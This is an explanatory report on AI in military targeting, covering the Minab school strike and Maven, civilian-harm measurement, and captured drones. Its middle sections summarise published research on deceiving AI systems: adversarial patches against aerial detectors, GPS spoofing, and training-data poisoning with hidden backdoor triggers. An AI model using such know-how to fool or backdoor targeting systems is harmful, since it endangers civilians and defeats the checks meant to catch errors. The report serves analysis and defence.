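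Whether AI contributed is unresolved. The New York Times reported in March that investigators had examined whether AI models or other data-processing programs were to blame. A week later, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that former military officials and people familiar with the campaign blamed humans. These sources may well be right, but most are anonymous, and people close to a military that has just adopted AI have a reason to defend it.

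Blaming humans also does not rule out a role for software. There are at least three possibilities:

- Software found the building and proposed it as a new target.
- People had listed the building years earlier, and software gave the old entry a high priority without anyone checking it again.
- Software had nothing to do with this target, but the pace of the campaign left people less time to notice the mistake.

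If the failures went back years, the first possibility is unlikely, but the other two remain open. Investigators could probably tell those two apart by finding out when the building entered the target list, whether Maven changed its priority, and what the approving officer saw on the screen. In both cases, people would be responsible for the outdated entry, and the software would have made the entry easier to act on.

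*Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that a Ukrainian drone developer saw a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare in Minab. The comparison is partly useful, because a drone that has locked onto a vehicle and a missile that flies to chosen coordinates both carry out a person's choice, whether or not that choice was right. But the drone pilot was looking at the target moments earlier, while the information behind the Minab strike may have been years old.

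### Time, information and refusal

The cases differ most clearly in what the person who approved an attack could see.

| Case | Time per decision | Information available | Power to refuse | Main kind of source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lavender | About 20 seconds in some cases | The software's mark and a quick check that the target was a man | Formally yes; one officer described himself as a stamp of approval | Anonymous witnesses; official denial |
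| Terminal guidance | Seconds or minutes, while the pilot has a picture | Live video of the target | Yes, until the link fails | Manufacturers and combat footage |
| Molniya with no antenna | None after launch | Whatever planners knew beforehand | Only before launch | Inference from wreckage |
| Maven in Iran | Not published | Combined intelligence and a ranked list | Yes, according to officials | Official statements |
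| Minab school | Not published | Outdated intelligence about the building | Unknown | UN investigators; anonymous officials |

Time is the easiest of these to report, and it gets most of the attention. The strike on the school in Minab shows why time alone is not enough. The school was a fixed building, so the target itself did not require a decision within seconds. An officer with an hour to decide might still have approved the strike if the only information was an old database entry. A recent satellite picture might have led the officer to reject it within a minute. The UN mission described the school as clearly identifiable.

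There is very little evidence about officers refusing AI recommendations, and nobody has published how often it happened in these three wars. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, argues in Democracy Now!'s *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain* that people tend to accept AI recommendations without corroborating them, but the experiments support this only in some conditions. A formal right to refuse also takes more effort to use in some systems than in others. Talbert gives the example of a screen on which questioning a target takes five clicks and approving it takes one. He suggests that a person should have to state in one sentence why a target qualifies before authorising a strike. An officer who had to write "this is an arms depot because" might have looked for a recent picture, though she might also have copied the description from the database.

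Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 does not cover software that recommends targets to people. A loitering munition that searched for launchers by itself could need approval from three senior officials, but software that proposed 1,000 targets a day for crewed aircraft would not. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to name one accountable person for each attack that uses such software, require people to review each target carefully at every stage, and keep logs that investigators can read. The logs would probably make the most difference, because without them nobody could tell whether the careful reviews took place.

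### Did AI raise or lower civilian harm?

*When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) finds no evidence that Project Maven reduced harm or made strikes more accurate, a benefit that supporters often claim for targeting software. It describes the 2019 American raid on Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in the Syrian village of Barisha. Maven detected a vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Two men died and a third, Barakat, lost an arm. Barakat said that they were farm workers on their way home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim of civilian harm and never released the results of a second review.

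If this account is right, software led directly to an attack that would not otherwise have happened, even though a person ordered it. This is one case, and the same detector might have found real attackers on other nights. A rise in civilian deaths after an army adopts AI also does not prove that the software caused it, because the army may have started fighting in cities or relaxed its rules about acceptable harm at about the same time.

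Software could also prevent mistakes. In *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, Lewis and Ilachinski (2022) complained that the debate had focused on keeping AI from being indiscriminate and neglected how it might protect civilians. Some targeting experts favour automatically checking target lists against public services such as Google Maps, according to The Decoder. If the school in Minab appeared there, such a check could have flagged it for a person to examine. The software would not have to weigh proportionality, and the check would add very little delay.

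The total effect depends on the number of strikes as well as their accuracy:

civilian deaths = number of strikes × average civilian deaths per strike

Take a hypothetical army that makes 1,000 strikes, which kill an average of 0.4 civilians each, or 400 in all. New software halves the average to 0.2 but helps the army make 3,000 strikes, so 600 civilians die. The army could truthfully say that its strikes had become twice as safe, and its critics could point to the 50% rise in civilian deaths. Which figure matters more depends partly on whether the extra strikes shortened the war, which is even harder to measure.

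Even with perfect information about who died, researchers can't compare strikes that used AI with strikes that didn't unless they know which ones used it. According to Newswav, the United States may not be recording this. Jessica Dorsey, quoted in the same article, argues that a state has a responsibility to know.

Independent casualty counts would be necessary too. After American strikes in Iraq in early 2024, Central Command's chief technology officer said publicly that Maven had helped to identify the targets. Airwars cited local reports of up to three civilian deaths and said the Pentagon later admitted one civilian casualty, whom Airwars identified as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. News outlets can also report the same findings differently. The UN mission also investigated an American strike on a sports complex in Lamerd, for which Central Command denied responsibility.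 From the mission's findings, the Associated Press reported 22 civilians killed, while Reuters reported 22 killed and wounded.

Researchers would then have to compare strikes with similar types of target, weapons, numbers of people nearby and rules of engagement. Otherwise, if officers use software mainly for moving vehicles in towns and older lists for isolated bunkers, the software will look dangerous because it was used on harder targets. The comparison would also include the targets that officers rejected, how long they spent on each target and what they could see. An army that introduced the software in some units before others could compare the two groups over the same months, which would rule out some other explanations for any difference.

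An army could test how well officers catch mistakes, without a war, by running exercises with planted false targets. It could use old target lists that contain errors it has since discovered, such as a depot that had become a school, and compare officers who work with the software, without it, and with an automatic map check. The exercises would not show whether commanders in a real campaign would use the time the software saves to check targets more carefully or to attack more of them.

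## Tests that deceive sensors, navigation and target recognition

American forces hit the school in Minab because their information was out of date. An enemy can deliberately cause similar mistakes by changing what a weapon's camera records, the navigation signals the weapon receives or the examples used to train its software. Researchers have tested all three methods, mostly on civilian software and civilian drones.

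### Adversarial examples

Image-recognition software learns from labelled pictures. An adversarial example is a picture that someone has altered to make the software's answer wrong, often so slightly that a person would not notice. If x is the picture, y its correct label and L the software's error, the attacker looks for a small change d that makes this error as large as possible:

L(x + d, y), with d below a set size

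Small random changes to an image's pixels usually have little effect, but a deliberately chosen change of the same size has a much larger one. It shifts each pixel in whichever direction increases the error, and thousands of tiny effects add up.

Attackers can fool recognition software without having a copy of it. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues at the research organisation RAND (2022) trained a model that labelled 73 per cent of a set of small photographs correctly. When they attacked it with full knowledge of its workings, its accuracy fell to 8 per cent. They then attacked it as if they knew neither its design nor its training pictures. They built a substitute model, found changes to the photographs that fooled the substitute, and used those changes on the original. Its accuracy was then 18 per cent, so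 secrecy helped only a little.

In these tests the researchers could edit the pictures directly. An enemy would have to break into a drone's computer to do that, and as Zhang and colleagues point out, an intruder with that access could do worse. The more practical military question is whether an enemy can get the same effect by changing the object in front of the camera.

### Printed patterns seen from the air

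A printed pattern has to work from many heights and angles, in colours that a printer can produce, and after the camera has blurred its fine detail. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, measured part of this difficulty in simulation. When they fitted a separate printable pattern to each of 24 aerial pictures, all 24 attacks succeeded, but a single pattern meant for every vehicle succeeded on 42 per cent of them. Published images of a vehicle vanishing completely may therefore show an attack that works only on that photograph.

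Zhang and colleagues tried printed patches on a real Jeep, filmed by a drone flying at up to 400 feet (about 120 metres). They designed the patches with full knowledge of the three detection models they were attacking. Digital versions cut detection almost to zero. The printed ones caused detection errors at low altitude, such as detecting the Jeep as two objects, but stopped working above about 100 feet.

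They also calculated that a patch that hid a vehicle in 99 per cent of video frames would still let the software identify it every 3.3 seconds, often enough to track it. This assumes that the software's chance of identifying the vehicle in one frame is independent of the others. Neighbouring frames look almost the same, so failures to identify it would probably cluster, and the vehicle could stay hidden for much longer.

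A newer test had more success from higher up. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, put printed sheets of about 1.2 by 0.8 metres on the roofs of three real cars. From 40 metres, the detector's average confidence score for the cars fell to between 20 and 34 per cent of its normal level. From 60 metres, it fell to 21 per cent in one test in the shade, but only to 51 and 75 per cent in two tests in the sun.

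Such a drop hides a car only if it takes the score below the detector's threshold. If the detector normally gives a car a score of 0.9 and reports anything above 0.5, a fall to 34 per cent would hide the car, but a fall to 75 per cent would not. Woo and Lee also knew the workings of the detector they tested, YOLOv3, a model from 2018.

Much of the effect may have come from covering the roof, whatever the pattern. In the digital version of the test, a roof patch with a random pattern reduced a standard accuracy score from 56 to 20, and the optimised pattern reduced it to 6. Outdoors, Woo and Lee compared patched cars with bare ones, so those results can't separate the effect of the pattern's design from that of covering the roof.

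Shrestha and colleagues did separate them, by comparing each optimised pattern with a plain patch of the same size. The pattern's design added at most 2.6 percentage points to the success rate against four models that draw boxes around vehicles. It added far more against some models that outline vehicles pixel by pixel. The table gives simulated results for one of these pixel-by-pixel models, which they had used to design the pattern.

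| Viewing conditions | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Camera within 10° of directly overhead | 28.9% |
| 30° to 40° from overhead | 7.4% |
| 60° to 70° from overhead | 0% |
| Height of 19 to 30 metres, nearly overhead | 69.1% |
| 30 to 40 metres, nearly overhead | 18.2% |
| 50 to 63 metres, nearly overhead | 3.6% |
| Morning, midday and evening light | 17.4%, 11.8% and 10.8% |

Height and angle mattered much more than the time of day. The model also mattered, since the same kind of pattern succeeded about 78 per cent of the time against one model that the researchers had not used in the design, and 2 per cent against another. An enemy who did not know which model a drone carried could not predict how well the pattern would work.

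Shrestha and colleagues then printed the pattern and photographed it on two toy vehicles. None of the 21 attempts at comparable heights succeeded, but that is too few attempts to rule out the 12.1 per cent success rate predicted by the simulation. If the true success rate is p, the chance of 21 failures in a row is (1 − p)²¹, which only falls to 5 per cent when p reaches 13.3 per cent. The photographs also came from only seven poses, which makes the real uncertainty larger.

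Tests against cameras on the ground have shown stronger effects, usually at much shorter range. In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026), a person detector failed to detect volunteers wearing printed patches. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) found that a detector's accuracy under attack rose from 60 to 85 per cent as the camera moved back to nine metres, and that brighter light also weakened the attack.

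Distance can help or hinder a detector, because the camera loses detail of both the pattern and the person. In *AdvSerial* (2026), a person walked between 5 and 30 metres from the camera, and several detectors did worse as the distance grew. Three versions of YOLO did worst, while two detectors of other designs were more reliable at close range but did worse further away.

A drone hunting for launchers would probably search from well above 60 metres, where a roof patch would do little. It would then dive through the heights where patches work best. None of these experiments tested a diving weapon or a military detector. Wilson and Donnelly, in *Artificial Intelligence, Drones and Cyber Warfare*, state that adversaries already put such patches on or near military equipment, but give no figures on whether the patches work.

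### Striped lorries in Ukraine

Chapple reports in *Zebra Trucks* that by June 2026 Russian forces had tried a simpler method, painting some vehicles in patterns resembling the dazzle camouflage of First World War ships. The stripes make a lorry look unlike the lorries in the software's training pictures, and they do not need to match a weakness in a particular model.

Todd Humphreys, an engineer at the University of Texas, expects any one paint job to have "a brief shelf life", according to the Radionavigation Lab's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026). Ukraine could retrain its software on thousands of pictures of striped vehicles. An expert quoted in RUSI's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in 'zebra' camouflage* (2026) adds that whether the stripes work also depends on how drones combine ordinary and thermal cameras. None of these accounts gives the number of drones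 the stripes have fooled.

Experts disagree about how much retraining can fix. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that engineers often cannot patch weaknesses in machine learning the way they patch ordinary software. Zhang and colleagues say that updating a model against a particular attack is often trivial once someone has detected it. Both can be right, because retraining may defeat one pattern without stopping the enemy from finding another. Detecting an attack could take longer than retraining, because a drone that has no radio link and explodes at the end of its flight sends back no picture of the striped lorry that fooled it.

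### False satellite positions

A satellite navigation receiver works out its position from the arrival times of signals from several satellites. Radio waves travel about 300 metres in a microsecond, so a tiny timing error causes a large position error. Civil GPS signals have a published format and, when researchers ran the best-known drone test, carried no signature to prove where they came from. A transmitter that imitated them could make a receiver calculate a false position. The American military encrypts its GPS signals, which makes them much harder to imitate.

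*Drone Hack* (Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys, 2012) describes that test, which took place in June 2012 at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. The target was an unmodified Hornet Mini, a small helicopter drone that police forces used and that cost about $80,000, according to WNCG's *Todd Humphreys' Radionavigation Lab Demonstrates First Successful 'Spoofing' of UAVs*. It hovered about 18 metres above the ground while the researchers transmitted false signals from 620 metres away. The signals indicated that the drone was rising, so its autopilot flew it downwards. A safety pilot stood by to stop it from going out of control.

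The drone failed despite its other sensors. It measured its height with an altimeter and ignored the height from GPS, but its software still used GPS vertical speed to estimate how its height was changing. A weapon with several sensors can therefore still go wrong because of one, if its software combines their data badly.

The test did not show that an enemy could hijack a drone and fly it home. Shepard and colleagues controlled the drone only briefly, and they needed to know its true position constantly to within metres. They found it easy to make a drone crash but difficult to steer it precisely. They also owned the drone and knew how it worked. They did not test military signals, so the result is weak evidence about aircraft that use them, such as the American RQ-170 that Iran captured in 2011 by a disputed method.

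But an enemy may not need to steer a drone precisely, because even a crude false position can lead it outside its permitted area. Shepard and colleagues estimated in 2012 that more than 100 university researchers could build a sophisticated spoofer within a year, and that cheaper commercial equipment could already disrupt a drone's navigation.

### Poisoned training data and hidden triggers

An enemy who can reach a model's training data can poison it, which means adding or altering examples to make the model unreliable before anyone installs it on a weapon. If many pictures of rocket launchers are labeled "bus", the model may miss launchers. Testers should notice that, because the model would do badly on ordinary pictures of launchers.

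A hidden trigger is harder to find because the model behaves normally until a particular object or arrangement appears, and then gives the answer the attacker chose. A million ordinary test pictures would not reveal it if none of them contained the trigger.

*CIS-BA* (2025) used the way objects interact in a scene to trigger the attack, instead of a visible mark on one of them. The attack succeeded almost every time in four real-world videos with varied lighting, angles and distances, and its success rate fell by only 5 per cent in two harder videos. It was much more reliable than any of the printed patterns tested from the air, because the attackers had changed the model itself. But an enemy would first need access to the training process, and the experiment did not test how hard that would be to get.

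No confirmed case of a poisoned military targeting system appears to be public, but this is weak reassurance because a victim might not know about the poisoning and would have reasons to keep quiet. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) argues that ordinary cyber-attacks on the AI parts of a system are often more practical than mathematical attacks on the model, if the attacker has access. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023) says strong cyber defence is probably the first line of protection against most adversarial attacks on US Air Force AI.

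An enemy could also corrupt target-recognition software without hacking it, by staging scenes that an army then films at the front and uses for retraining. If Russia parked striped lorries beside civilian ones for a month, careless labelling could train the software to treat stripes as a sign of a launcher or to ignore them.

### Decoys

The best evidence from war is for a much cruder deception. *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (Maurin, 2026) describes the unarmed foam and wooden drones that Russia sends into Ukraine alongside armed ones. Each carries a lens that reflects radar strongly enough to make it resemble an armed Shahed. According to media reports, about half of the drones in these attacks are decoys.

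Maurin puts the price of the decoys at under $10,000, while a Western surface-to-air missile costs from several hundred thousand dollars to several million. A defender who fires a $500,000 missile at a decoy spends at least fifty times as much as the attacker. Ukraine's Sting interceptor drone costs $2,500, so a defender who destroys the decoy with a single Sting may spend less than the attacker. Decoys are therefore most useful against an army that has only expensive ways to shoot them down.

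A decoy also does not require knowing which software the enemy uses, and it can deceive people as well as machines. Maurin, who fought in Ukraine and founded a company that develops decoys, has a commercial interest in their success, but he says that their effect on automated classifiers is a hypothesis and that he has not observed it.

Zhang and colleagues also found that simple methods could match or beat sophisticated ones. Software that identified speakers by voice was right 82 per cent of the time. Adding carefully calculated noise reduced this to 70 per cent, while lowering the recording's sampling rate reduced it to 32 per cent. The comparison is a little unfair, because other researchers had designed the noise to fool software that transcribes speech.

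In a simulated radar test, researchers put a metal reflector about 30 centimetres wide on each vehicle. The software's accuracy score fell from 57 to 32, then recovered to 56 after they retrained it on images that included reflectors. Reflectors scattered at random had no effect. A real reflector might help the enemy, because someone who saw the bright spot on a radar image could send a camera for a closer look.

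### Defences

Using several types of sensor is probably the best general defence. A printed pattern on a launcher's roof does not change its radar image, and paint alone may not hide a hot engine. If three sensors each make mistakes 10 per cent of the time, independently of one another, a majority will be wrong only 2.8 per cent of the time. The benefit disappears if one decoy imitates the launcher's shape, heat and radar reflection, because all three sensors then make the same mistake.

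The software that combines the sensors can also fail. Zhang and colleagues cite the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The car had a camera, radar and a laser scanner, but in the last 5.6 seconds before the crash its software changed its classification of her at least six times. Each change erased the record of her earlier movement. A weapon that kept each object's history would be harder to fool with a pattern that works in only some frames.

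Some defences have made models easier to fool. Zhang and colleagues tested training three separate models, so that an army could replace one if an enemy stole it. Each learned from only a third of the pictures, and under attack they got 10 to 12 per cent right, compared with 18 per cent for a single model trained on all the pictures.

For navigation, a digital signature can prove that a message came from a real satellite. Europe's Galileo system has introduced signed navigation messages for civil users. Signatures do not stop jamming, and an enemy may still be able to record genuine signals and rebroadcast them late. Shepard and colleagues recommend combining spoofing detection with a way to fly without GPS. This combination protects people on the ground only if the weapon also stops attacking when it can no longer determine its position.

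Armies can look for the remaining weaknesses by attacking their own systems. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran the GARD programme to develop defences against deceptive inputs, and tools for testing those defences. A later programme, SABER, aims to build a team that attacks battlefield AI as an enemy would. Such tests need real objects and cameras. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* found that one defence performed well on digital images but worse than many others against printed patches.

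### When a reviewer would notice

The table is for systems in which software searches the video and sends a human reviewer only the targets it finds. The reviewer can catch some of these deceptions at a glance, but not those that keep the software from finding a target, because she never sees that video.

| Deception | What the reviewer sees | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Stripes or a printed pattern hide a launcher | Nothing, because the software raises no alert | A person watching the unfiltered video, or radar |
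| A pattern or hidden trigger makes a civilian lorry count as a launcher | An ordinary lorry with the wrong label | Looking at the lorry before reading the label |
| Spoofing shifts the drone's position | A real scene in the wrong place on the map | Comparing roads and buildings with the map |
| A physical decoy imitates a launcher | Something that looks like a launcher | Another type of sensor, or a record of whether it ever moves or fires |

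A pilot watching the video would immediately recognise a striped lorry. According to TWZ's *Russian Trucks Get 'Dazzle' Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones*, the paint is presumably meant to defeat the automatic search, before a person gets involved. If the search misses the lorry, nobody is asked to approve a strike, so human approval cannot correct the error.

Failing to detect a launcher mostly harms the army that missed it. False alerts put civilians in more danger, but the patch tests above provide little evidence about them because they were designed to hide vehicles or people from detection. Zhang and colleagues left decoys that cause false alerts to future work. It is therefore still unclear how easily an enemy could make a weapon mistake a school bus for a launcher, or how often a reviewer would stop the strike.

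Checking a suspicious target can also reveal information to the enemy. In January 2025, Maurin's unit near Pokrovsk did not know who held a trench. Maurin knew the Russians were listening to the radio, so he pretended to be in the trench and called for help. Two minutes later, a Ukrainian drone filmed two soldiers coming out of a bunker to search it. Checking the report was sensible, but it showed the Ukrainians who held the trench.

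## Field records of captured, hijacked and copied weapons

Maurin's trick near Pokrovsk worked because the Russians were listening to Ukrainian radio. Enemies have also watched video from drones, located aircraft by their identification signals and taken apart drones that landed almost intact. The evidence is strongest when a captor has displayed a weapon or published a list of its parts. Claims about a captured weapon's software are harder to check, and most come from one side in a war.

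### Vietnam, Iraq and Iran

In the Vietnam War, Soviet-built MiG fighters carried IFF transponders so that North Vietnamese controllers could recognise them. American engineers learned how the transponders worked, reportedly with the help of captured equipment, and built a device that could pick up or trigger their replies. The US Air Force first carried it on radar aircraft in 1967. It later fitted a version called Combat Tree to F-4 fighters, whose crews could then identify and locate a MiG before they could see it.

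Insurgents in Iraq intercepted video from American Predator drones without any captured equipment, the Wall Street Journal reported in December 2009. The drones sent some video unencrypted, and the insurgents picked it up with commercial software that cost as little as $26. American forces had found recordings of it on the insurgents' laptops. The newspaper found no evidence that the insurgents had taken control of a drone, but the video could show them which roads and houses the drone's operators were watching. American officials had known about the weakness since flying drones over Bosnia in the 1990s, but had assumed that local enemies would not know how to exploit it.

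In December 2011 Iran displayed an almost intact RQ-170, a stealthy American reconnaissance drone. An Iranian engineer told The Christian Science Monitor that specialists had jammed its control link and fed it false satellite positions, so it landed in Iran as if it were at its base in Afghanistan. American officials said it had malfunctioned.

The display proves that Iran had the drone but not how Iran got it. A drone that glided down after a fault might also have survived, and banners hid this one's underside, where a rough landing could have left damage. Iran later built drones of the same shape. In 2018 Israel shot one down and described it as a copy of the RQ-170. The airframe's shape was therefore useful to Iran, but no public evidence shows that Iran reproduced the American sensors, stealth coating or encryption.

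### Hijacking in flight

The best-documented hijackings are demonstrations on civilian drones. In 2016 the security researcher Nils Rodday showed that he could take control of a quadcopter model that police used, because its radio links were poorly protected. Companies also sell equipment that takes over common hobby drones and lands them, mainly to protect airports and public events.

There seems to be no well-documented public case of an enemy taking command of an autonomous weapon in flight and using it to attack its owner. This may be partly because hijacking is rarely worth the effort. An attack drone may explode within the hour, and a defender who can reach its radio link can usually jam it more easily than forge its owner's commands. Ukraine has diverted Russian drones by spoofing, which means sending false navigation signals rather than taking command of the drone.

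In 2025 there were reports of original owners retaking control of drones that an enemy had captured and reused. According to the news site Euromaidan Press, which summarised a Forbes article, a Reddit post with a video listed three things that malware in Ukrainian drones could do: burn out the USB port, stop anyone from reinstalling the drone's software, or take over a reused drone and reveal its new operator's location. Straight Arrow News' *Ukraine using drones loaded with malware to disrupt Russian operations* reported that the video appeared to come from Russian sources.

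A Russian soldier has little reason to invent a Ukrainian trick, so the video is some evidence that captors met a real obstacle. But neither report cites a laboratory analysis, and nobody has shown how many drones carried the malware. Blocking new software is the most plausible of the effects, since many ordinary devices do it. Retaking a drone is the most doubtful, because the malware would need a radio connection that still worked after the captors had modified the drone. It could also be risky for Ukraine, because Russian engineers who found the hidden way in might use it against drones Ukraine was still flying.

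### The captured Hornet

The Hornet is an American-made attack drone that Ukraine uses mainly against lorries on supply roads far behind the front. According to Shumlianskyi's *American Hornet* (2026), the drone's software marks possible targets on a screen and the operator decides which to attack. If the link to the operator fails after the drone has locked on to a target, the drone can finish its dive alone.

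Russia has had many chances to recover one. A defence source told Janes that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornets in three months, as Rozouvan (2026) reported in September. Suppose that one Hornet in 1,000 came down with its memory readable. The chance that at least one of 10,000 did so would be:

1 − (1 − 0.001)^10,000 ≈ 99.995%

If the figure were one in 10,000, the chance would still be 63 per cent. This assumes that the failures are independent, and some readable drones would never be found. Even so, an army that uses this many drones should plan for the enemy to have a readable one.

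In May 2026, Euromaidan Press' *Russia captures Hornet AI drone that Ukraine uses to cut logistics* reported that Russian forces had captured and dismantled a Hornet, but that the software that makes it work was missing. The capture is well supported, but the article does not explain how anyone outside Russia knew the software was missing. The claim is believable because the drone has a programmable self-destruct mode, but it could also be a guess or an attempt to reassure Ukraine's supporters.

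Russians had already learned a good deal about the Hornet from wreckage, without access to its software. Shumlianskyi's description relies on their studies of the debris, which identified the motor, battery, cameras, radio bands and satellite receiver. The receiver's antennas had no extra shielding against jamming, so he thought the drone might navigate mainly by its camera and motion sensors and use satellite signals only as a check. Russians also reported that automatic dives sometimes missed because the drone failed to allow for small obstacles, and a driver can use that knowledge without understanding the drone's code.

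Dmitry Kuzyakin, who heads design at a Russian drone centre, has since made much larger claims. In October he said that the Hornet flies a set distance in a set direction to a road stored in its map, turns along it and looks for types of object listed in a database (Lenta.ru, *Миф об «умном ИИ» в дроне ВСУ Hornet развеяли*, 2026). On 6 December he told the state news agency TASS that his engineers had broken into the drone's computer, made it fly simulated missions and attack simulated targets until they understood it, and obtained communication protocols and data libraries (Миронов, *Российские инженеры взломали мозг украинского дрона "Хорнет"*, 2026).

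This is technically plausible, because engineers often test a drone's computer by feeding it simulated sensor data. But the report includes no code, test results or independent examination, and Kuzyakin has a professional interest in appearing to have beaten an American weapon. His October description isn't proof either, since he could have inferred most of it from wreckage and flight paths.

If the claim is true, the simulation matters more than the protocols. Engineers could show the computer thousands of pictures of lorries with different paint, covers and loads to find out which ones it missed. Until now Russia seems to have had to guess, as with the striped lorries that Chapple described. Ukraine could respond by changing the software, and the public announcement of the break-in gives it a good reason to hurry. Shumlianskyi notes that the manufacturer makes changes quickly as it learns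 from combat.

### What Ukraine found in the V2U

Ukraine has published much more about the V2U, a Russian attack drone that can reportedly search for targets by itself. According to *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone* (Hubina, 2025), Ukrainian defence intelligence identified the drone's computer in June 2025 as a Chinese Leetop model with a Jetson Orin, a small AI processor made by the American company Nvidia. The drone had only one satellite navigation module. It appears to navigate by comparing its camera's view with stored pictures of the ground, according to C-UAS Hub's *Ukraine reveals AI-guided Russian drone built with foreign components*.

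The investigators also recovered software. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026) reports that their analysis pointed to planned versions of the V2U, including one for carrying supplies. Bondar adds that the drone reportedly uses YOLOv5, an image-recognition network that anyone can download.

This is probably the best public evidence that a captor can get software out of an AI-guided weapon, but it does not show that Ukraine has the V2U's trained model. YOLOv5 is a general design, and a particular copy can recognise military vehicles because of its weights, the numbers it learned from training pictures. Bondar does not report that anyone extracted the weights, ran the model or used it to find a disguise that works.

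Capturing several versions also showed how the design was changing. V2Us that Ukraine recovered in June and July 2025 carried modems. One had a SIM card from a Ukrainian mobile operator, so a Russian pilot could have flown it over Ukraine's own telephone network. Those recovered in October and November had no modem. As with the Molniya that had no antenna, this suggests that no pilot was steering them but does not show how they chose their targets. Ukraine also could not stop these later drones by blocking a SIM card.

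### Cutting Russia off from Starlink

Russia had also come to depend on Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, a much larger network that Ukraine used. Starlink did not work inside Russia, but terminals that Russian forces had obtained unofficially worked near Ukraine, according to Euromaidan Press (2026). Russian units used them for communication and for strikes far behind the front. The Institute for the Study of War links Russia's heavier attacks on Ukrainian supply lines in January 2026 to the fitting of terminals to large numbers of Russian drones.

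The network accepted Russia's terminals because it could not reliably distinguish Russian users in Ukraine from Ukrainian ones, so Russia did not need to hack or capture anything to use it.

SpaceX and Ukraine fixed this in two steps (DroneXL, 2026). They first cut the connection of any terminal moving faster than about 75 to 90 kilometres an hour, which affected drones but not soldiers in a trench. They then restricted service to terminals on an approved list. Users registered through the military's DELTA system or the government app Diia, according to Kolomychenko (2026). The two steps probably explain why the Institute for the Study of War dates the cut-off to 1 February, while OSW (2026), a Polish research centre, dates it to 5 February.

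Russian sources confirm that the measure worked. The Insider's *Russian war bloggers report Starlink outages after Kyiv announces "whitelists"* collected reports of terminals failing on the evening of 4 February. The War Zone's *Russian Forces In Ukraine Scramble To Overcome Musk's Starlink Restrictions* quotes the pro-war channel Two Majors describing a "massive failure". The bloggers support the Russian army and had no obvious reason to exaggerate its problems.

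The effect on the fighting is less certain:

| Reported effect | Source | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Drone pilots passed information by radio, which Ukrainians could intercept | A Ukrainian deputy battalion commander near Lyman | One sector |
| Fewer Russian assaults in some areas | An unnamed source in Ukraine's General Staff | No figures |
| Up to 15 per cent fewer drone attacks in the south | A Ukrainian military spokesman | The weather changed and Russian forces were regrouping |
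| Ukraine retook 201 square kilometres on 11–15 February | Euromaidan Press | Ukrainian officials did not comment; other causes are possible |

The commander's account in Post (2026), *'Don't believe in fairy tales'*, is the most convincing of these because he described messages he could intercept himself. bne IntelliNews' *Ukraine says Russian frontline activity drops after Starlink terminals blocked* (2026) reports fewer assaults, and *Starlink Shutdown Blunts Russia's Newest Battlefield Advantage* (2026) gives the 15 per cent figure. Russian forces kept advancing in some places. OSW's report of 10 February describes further gains in Kostiantynivka and says the Russians had partly regained the initiative in Kupiansk.

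Russia could also adapt to losing Starlink, which Kolomychenko considers replaceable. The Institute for the Study of War expected the loss to weaken Russia's long-range attacks but not end them. Ukrainian officials say Russia's own satellite terminals are lower quality and need larger dishes, which are easier to find and destroy.

Any Ukrainian unit that had failed to register a terminal would also lose its connection. The speed limit was a particular problem for Ukraine because Hornets can carry Starlink terminals and cruise at 100 to 120 kilometres an hour. Shumlianskyi still listed Starlink among the Hornet's links in May, so Ukraine probably obtained an exception for its own drones. The list only records which terminals have permission, so a Russian unit that captured a registered terminal, or persuaded someone to register one for it, could presumably use it until somebody noticed.

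Starlink's operator could remotely cut off thousands of unauthorised users because every terminal had to connect to its network. An army can't remotely withdraw a captured drone's permission to fly if the drone has no communications link.

### Building an equivalent from ordinary parts

An enemy may not need to capture an AI-guided drone to obtain one. The V2U's processor, carrier board and reported network design are all commercial or openly available. Faragasso's *Russian Lancet-3 Kamikaze Drone Filled with Foreign Parts* used published photographs to identify components of the older Lancet-3, a Russian loitering munition. They included an Nvidia Jetson TX2, a Swiss navigation module and a Czech motor of a type popular with model-aircraft hobbyists. The motor's maker said that it had stopped selling to Russia in 2022 and that a third party had probably supplied this one.

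Newer Russian drones also contain foreign parts. Ukrainian intelligence found parts from six foreign countries and territories in the AI-guided Klyn, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine intel exposes foreign components inside Russia's new AI-powered Klyn drone* (2026). In October it identified an American sensor that improves autonomous navigation in a jet-powered Russian drone, Katola (2026) reported.

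Bondar provides the broadest count. From a Ukrainian database of electronics recovered from Russian weapons, she selected 705 drone components that could support AI.

| Component | Number | Share from companies based in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Processors | 465 | 57% |
| Memory units | 122 | 69% |
| Sensors | 118 | 38% |

These figures are strong evidence that sanctions have not kept American electronics out of Russian drones, but they do not measure how many of those drones use AI. Bondar included every processor that could theoretically run AI software, and one drone can contribute several parts to the total. The percentages also group parts by where the company has its headquarters, not by where the part was made or who sold it to Russia. Chinese companies made less than 9 per cent of the components, but Bondar describes China as the main route by which Western chips reach Russia.

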